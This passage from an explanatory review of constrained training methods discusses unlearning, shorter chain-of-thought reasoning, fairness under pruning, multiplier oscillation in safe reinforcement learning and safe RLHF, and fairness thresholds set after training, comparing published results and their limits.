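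The bound proved for CAPO does not cover the prompt that the method returns, because prompts are discrete text and the proof uses a hypothetical continuous space of prompts. Dong and colleagues also assume that the Lagrangian is smooth and strongly concave in that space, and that each rewrite tends to move in a direction that increases it. Their measurements on one trained rewriter agree with the last assumption.

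### Forgetting without losing other knowledge

Unlearning is meant to remove information such as private data from a trained model while preserving everything else. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) minimised a measure of how confidently the model predicts text about the unwanted material, while constraining the loss on material worth keeping to rise by at most a set fraction.

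This constraint makes it easy to satisfy the theoretical assumption that some model is strictly feasible, because the original model's own loss is slightly below the limit. Both losses are convex in the scores that the network computes for each possible next token, although not in its parameters. The problem therefore meets the standard conditions in a space of functions, and the remaining error comes from using a particular network.

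In one experiment, four models were made to forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The constrained method achieved the highest forgetting score on every model. Compared with the original models, its score for general usefulness was slightly higher on three and fell from 0.638 to 0.602 on the fourth.

The results on BBC news articles were less favourable. The table compares the constrained method with GradDiff, which adds the forgetting and retention losses with a fixed weight. Each figure measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct text, so a good method has high scores for material the model should retain and low scores for material it should forget.

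| Method | Llama 2 7B: to retain | Llama 2 7B: to forget | Llama 2 13B: to retain | Llama 2 13B: to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.555 | 0.610 | 0.430 | 0.632 |
| GradDiff, weight 1 | 0.482 | 0.331 | 0.488 | 0.287 |
| Constrained | 0.397 | 0.290 | 0.452 | 0.289 |

On the smaller model, the constrained method forgot the most but retained less than any other method tested. On the larger model, GradDiff did slightly better than the constrained method on both measures, even though all the competing methods used an untuned weight of 1. The drop in retention doesn't prove the model broke its constraint, because the constraint applied to the training loss and the table reports answer quality. But a user who set the constraint to protect the model's other knowledge could reasonably be disappointed.

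Entesari and colleagues also used a different forgetting loss from the methods they compared against, so even the good results on TOFU may come more from that loss than from the constraint. They did little tuning of their own method because training such large models is expensive.

### Shorter reasoning and missed limits

Language models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to. In *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) minimised response length while requiring accuracy to stay close to the original model's. As in unlearning, the original model is strictly feasible if the requirement allows any loss of accuracy.

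One method for shortening a model's responses has no multiplier. If accuracy on the current batch of questions is too far below the original model's, training takes a step to improve accuracy. Otherwise it takes a step to shorten the responses. A second stage then improves accuracy while keeping the length near what the first stage reached. Experiments compared it with O1-Pruner, which uses a fixed penalty coefficient, and with a primal-dual method that adjusts a multiplier. All the models were trained on mathematics problems.

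| Model | Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Original | 84.8% | 3,428 |
| | O1-Pruner, coefficient 1 | 83.1% | 2,723 |
| | O1-Pruner, coefficient 4 | 85.0% | 3,007 |
| | Primal-dual | 82.3% | 2,461 |
| | Alternating steps | 85.4% | 2,499 |
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 65.8% | 2,473 |
| | O1-Pruner, coefficient 4 | 62.7% | 1,394 |
| | Alternating steps | 63.0% | 1,361 |

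On the smaller model, the alternating method cut the length by 27% without losing accuracy, which neither fixed coefficient achieved. On four other sets of problems, it cut the average length by 11%, and average accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4%.

On the larger model, constrained training cut the length by 45%, but accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points, much more than a small tolerance would allow. The fixed penalty gave almost the same result. Training enforced the requirement on batches of training questions, so the model could still violate it on new ones.

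Meraj Hashemizadeh and colleagues found a similar problem in *Balancing Act* (2024). Removing connections from a network often reduces its accuracy much more for some groups than for others, so they limited the drop for each group. Networks trained with their method reliably stayed within the limits on the training data but often exceeded them on new data, as did those from competing methods. This is especially likely for small groups. If a group has 100 test examples and the network is right on 90% of them, the standard error of that accuracy is three percentage points, so the test can't reliably detect a drop of one or two points.

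### Unstable multipliers

Wu and colleagues avoided multipliers because, in their experience, poor settings cause oscillation or make training too cautious. On the smaller model, the primal-dual method they tested was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than their alternating method. They don't say how carefully they tuned the primal-dual method, so poor tuning may have put it at a disadvantage, as it does for penalties in other experiments. Part of the gap comes from the alternating method's second stage, which the primal-dual method lacked. With only one stage, the alternating method reached 84.5% accuracy.

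This instability has troubled researchers for years in safe reinforcement learning, where they train agents such as simulated robots to earn rewards while keeping a cost, such as the number of collisions, within a budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports that oscillating multipliers lead agents to break their constraints during training. The multiplier grows while the cost exceeds the budget, so it is largest just as the cost comes down to the budget. It then pushes the cost far below the budget, and the cost rises again as the multiplier slowly falls.

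A lender can ignore violations during training if the final model complies, but a physical robot that learns by acting can do damage before training ends.

Stooke and colleagues added damping of the kind described earlier, along with a term for how quickly the violation is changing. This reduced the oscillation and made results less sensitive to the settings, but the problem remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the agent can violate constraints if the multiplier reacts too slowly and become overly conservative if it reacts too aggressively. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes instability as a widely recognised challenge even with a single multiplier. Researchers are still proposing new controllers, such as the one in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*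 (2026), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

Extra controller terms add settings to tune. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used benchmark, lists the multiplier's initial value, its learning rate and three controller gains among the settings that affect performance. It warns that large gains can cause oscillation or make the multiplier too sensitive. A designer who replaces one penalty weight with these five settings may not have less tuning to do, although one combination may work for many constraint levels.

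A network that computes a multiplier for each situation may penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones, or lose penalties it learned earlier as the agent's behaviour changes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* proposes a quadratic penalty to stabilise training, much as the augmented Lagrangian does for a single multiplier.

Some researchers keep adjusting the multiplier after training. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) leave the trained network unchanged and raise a multiplier whenever an attempt at a task exceeds its cost budget. A larger multiplier makes actions with high predicted costs less likely on the next attempt. This lowered the average cost in all five simulated environments tested, but also lowered the final reward in four. Kwon and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee that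 the agent stays within budget. It predicts only the immediate cost of an action, but an action can also affect which situations the agent faces next.

### A guarantee for the last model

Oscillation is a particular problem for RLHF, because the developer deploys the final model rather than an average over training. Li and colleagues explain the oscillation with a simple game in which one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players follow their gradients with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so they spiral outwards. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started.

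Their remedy is an optimistic update, which uses the last two gradients to anticipate the next one. If gₜ is the current gradient for the multiplier, the method uses

$$2g_t-g_{t-1}=g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1}).$$

The right-hand side is the damped rule from earlier, with the damping coefficient equal to the step size. Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive.

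The last model and its multipliers provably approach the optimum at a geometric rate when training can choose any response probabilities. The proof assumes bounded rewards, strict feasibility, and an original model that gives every permitted response at least some minimum probability. Language models generally meet the last assumption, but the minimum is tiny. A response of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 10% has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and many responses are far less likely. For a real network, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on this minimum probability and on the errors in each update.

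The experiment used a language model with 7 billion parameters and the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. Li and colleagues deliberately chose large step sizes that made the standard primal-dual method unstable. The optimistic method stayed stable and met the safety constraint in training, and its responses scored higher on helpfulness and safety in evaluation.

This is good evidence that the optimistic method tolerates poor settings. It doesn't show that the method beats a well-tuned standard one, and the experiments included no comparison with a fixed penalty. They also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, so the scores would not reflect any harm that the cost model failed to detect. The tested version is simpler than the one in the theorem because it applies the optimistic correction only to the multiplier.

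### Adjusting thresholds after training

In fairness problems, adjusting decision thresholds after training is an alternative to constrained training that takes less computation. A lender can train an ordinary model to score applicants, then choose a separate acceptance threshold for each group so that the groups have similar error rates. Choosing the thresholds takes seconds, and if the requirement changes, the lender can choose new ones without retraining. Because there are only a few thresholds, the risk of overfitting is also much lower.

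André Cruz and Moritz Hardt tested this approach in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), using thousands of models on several tabular datasets. No other method they could evaluate, including Agarwal and colleagues' randomised approach, gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates.

Cruz and Hardt trace many earlier claims of improvement to two mistakes. Researchers had compared methods built on different underlying models, so a better model could look like a better fairness method. They had also compared methods that met the fairness requirement to different degrees. Cruz and Hardt corrected for both by choosing thresholds that undo a model's fairness adjustment, then adjusting every model to the same level of fairness.

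Constrained training of neural networks for fairness still has no standard, widely accepted method, as Andrii Kliachkin and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). They built a benchmark from US census data and compared algorithms, some of which had never had a working implementation before.

To apply thresholds, the lender needs to know each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and the law may forbid using that information. The method also has no obvious equivalent for requirements on free text, such as the accuracy of a language model's reasoning.

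Using separate thresholds to equalise error rates can break the lender's original rule, which limits changed decisions to 1%. Suppose the lender accepts men with a score of at least 0.50 and women with a score of at least 0.45. If 3% of applicants score between the two thresholds, switching their recorded gender changes the decision for all of them, so the flip rate is at least 3% even if the underlying model ignores gender completely.
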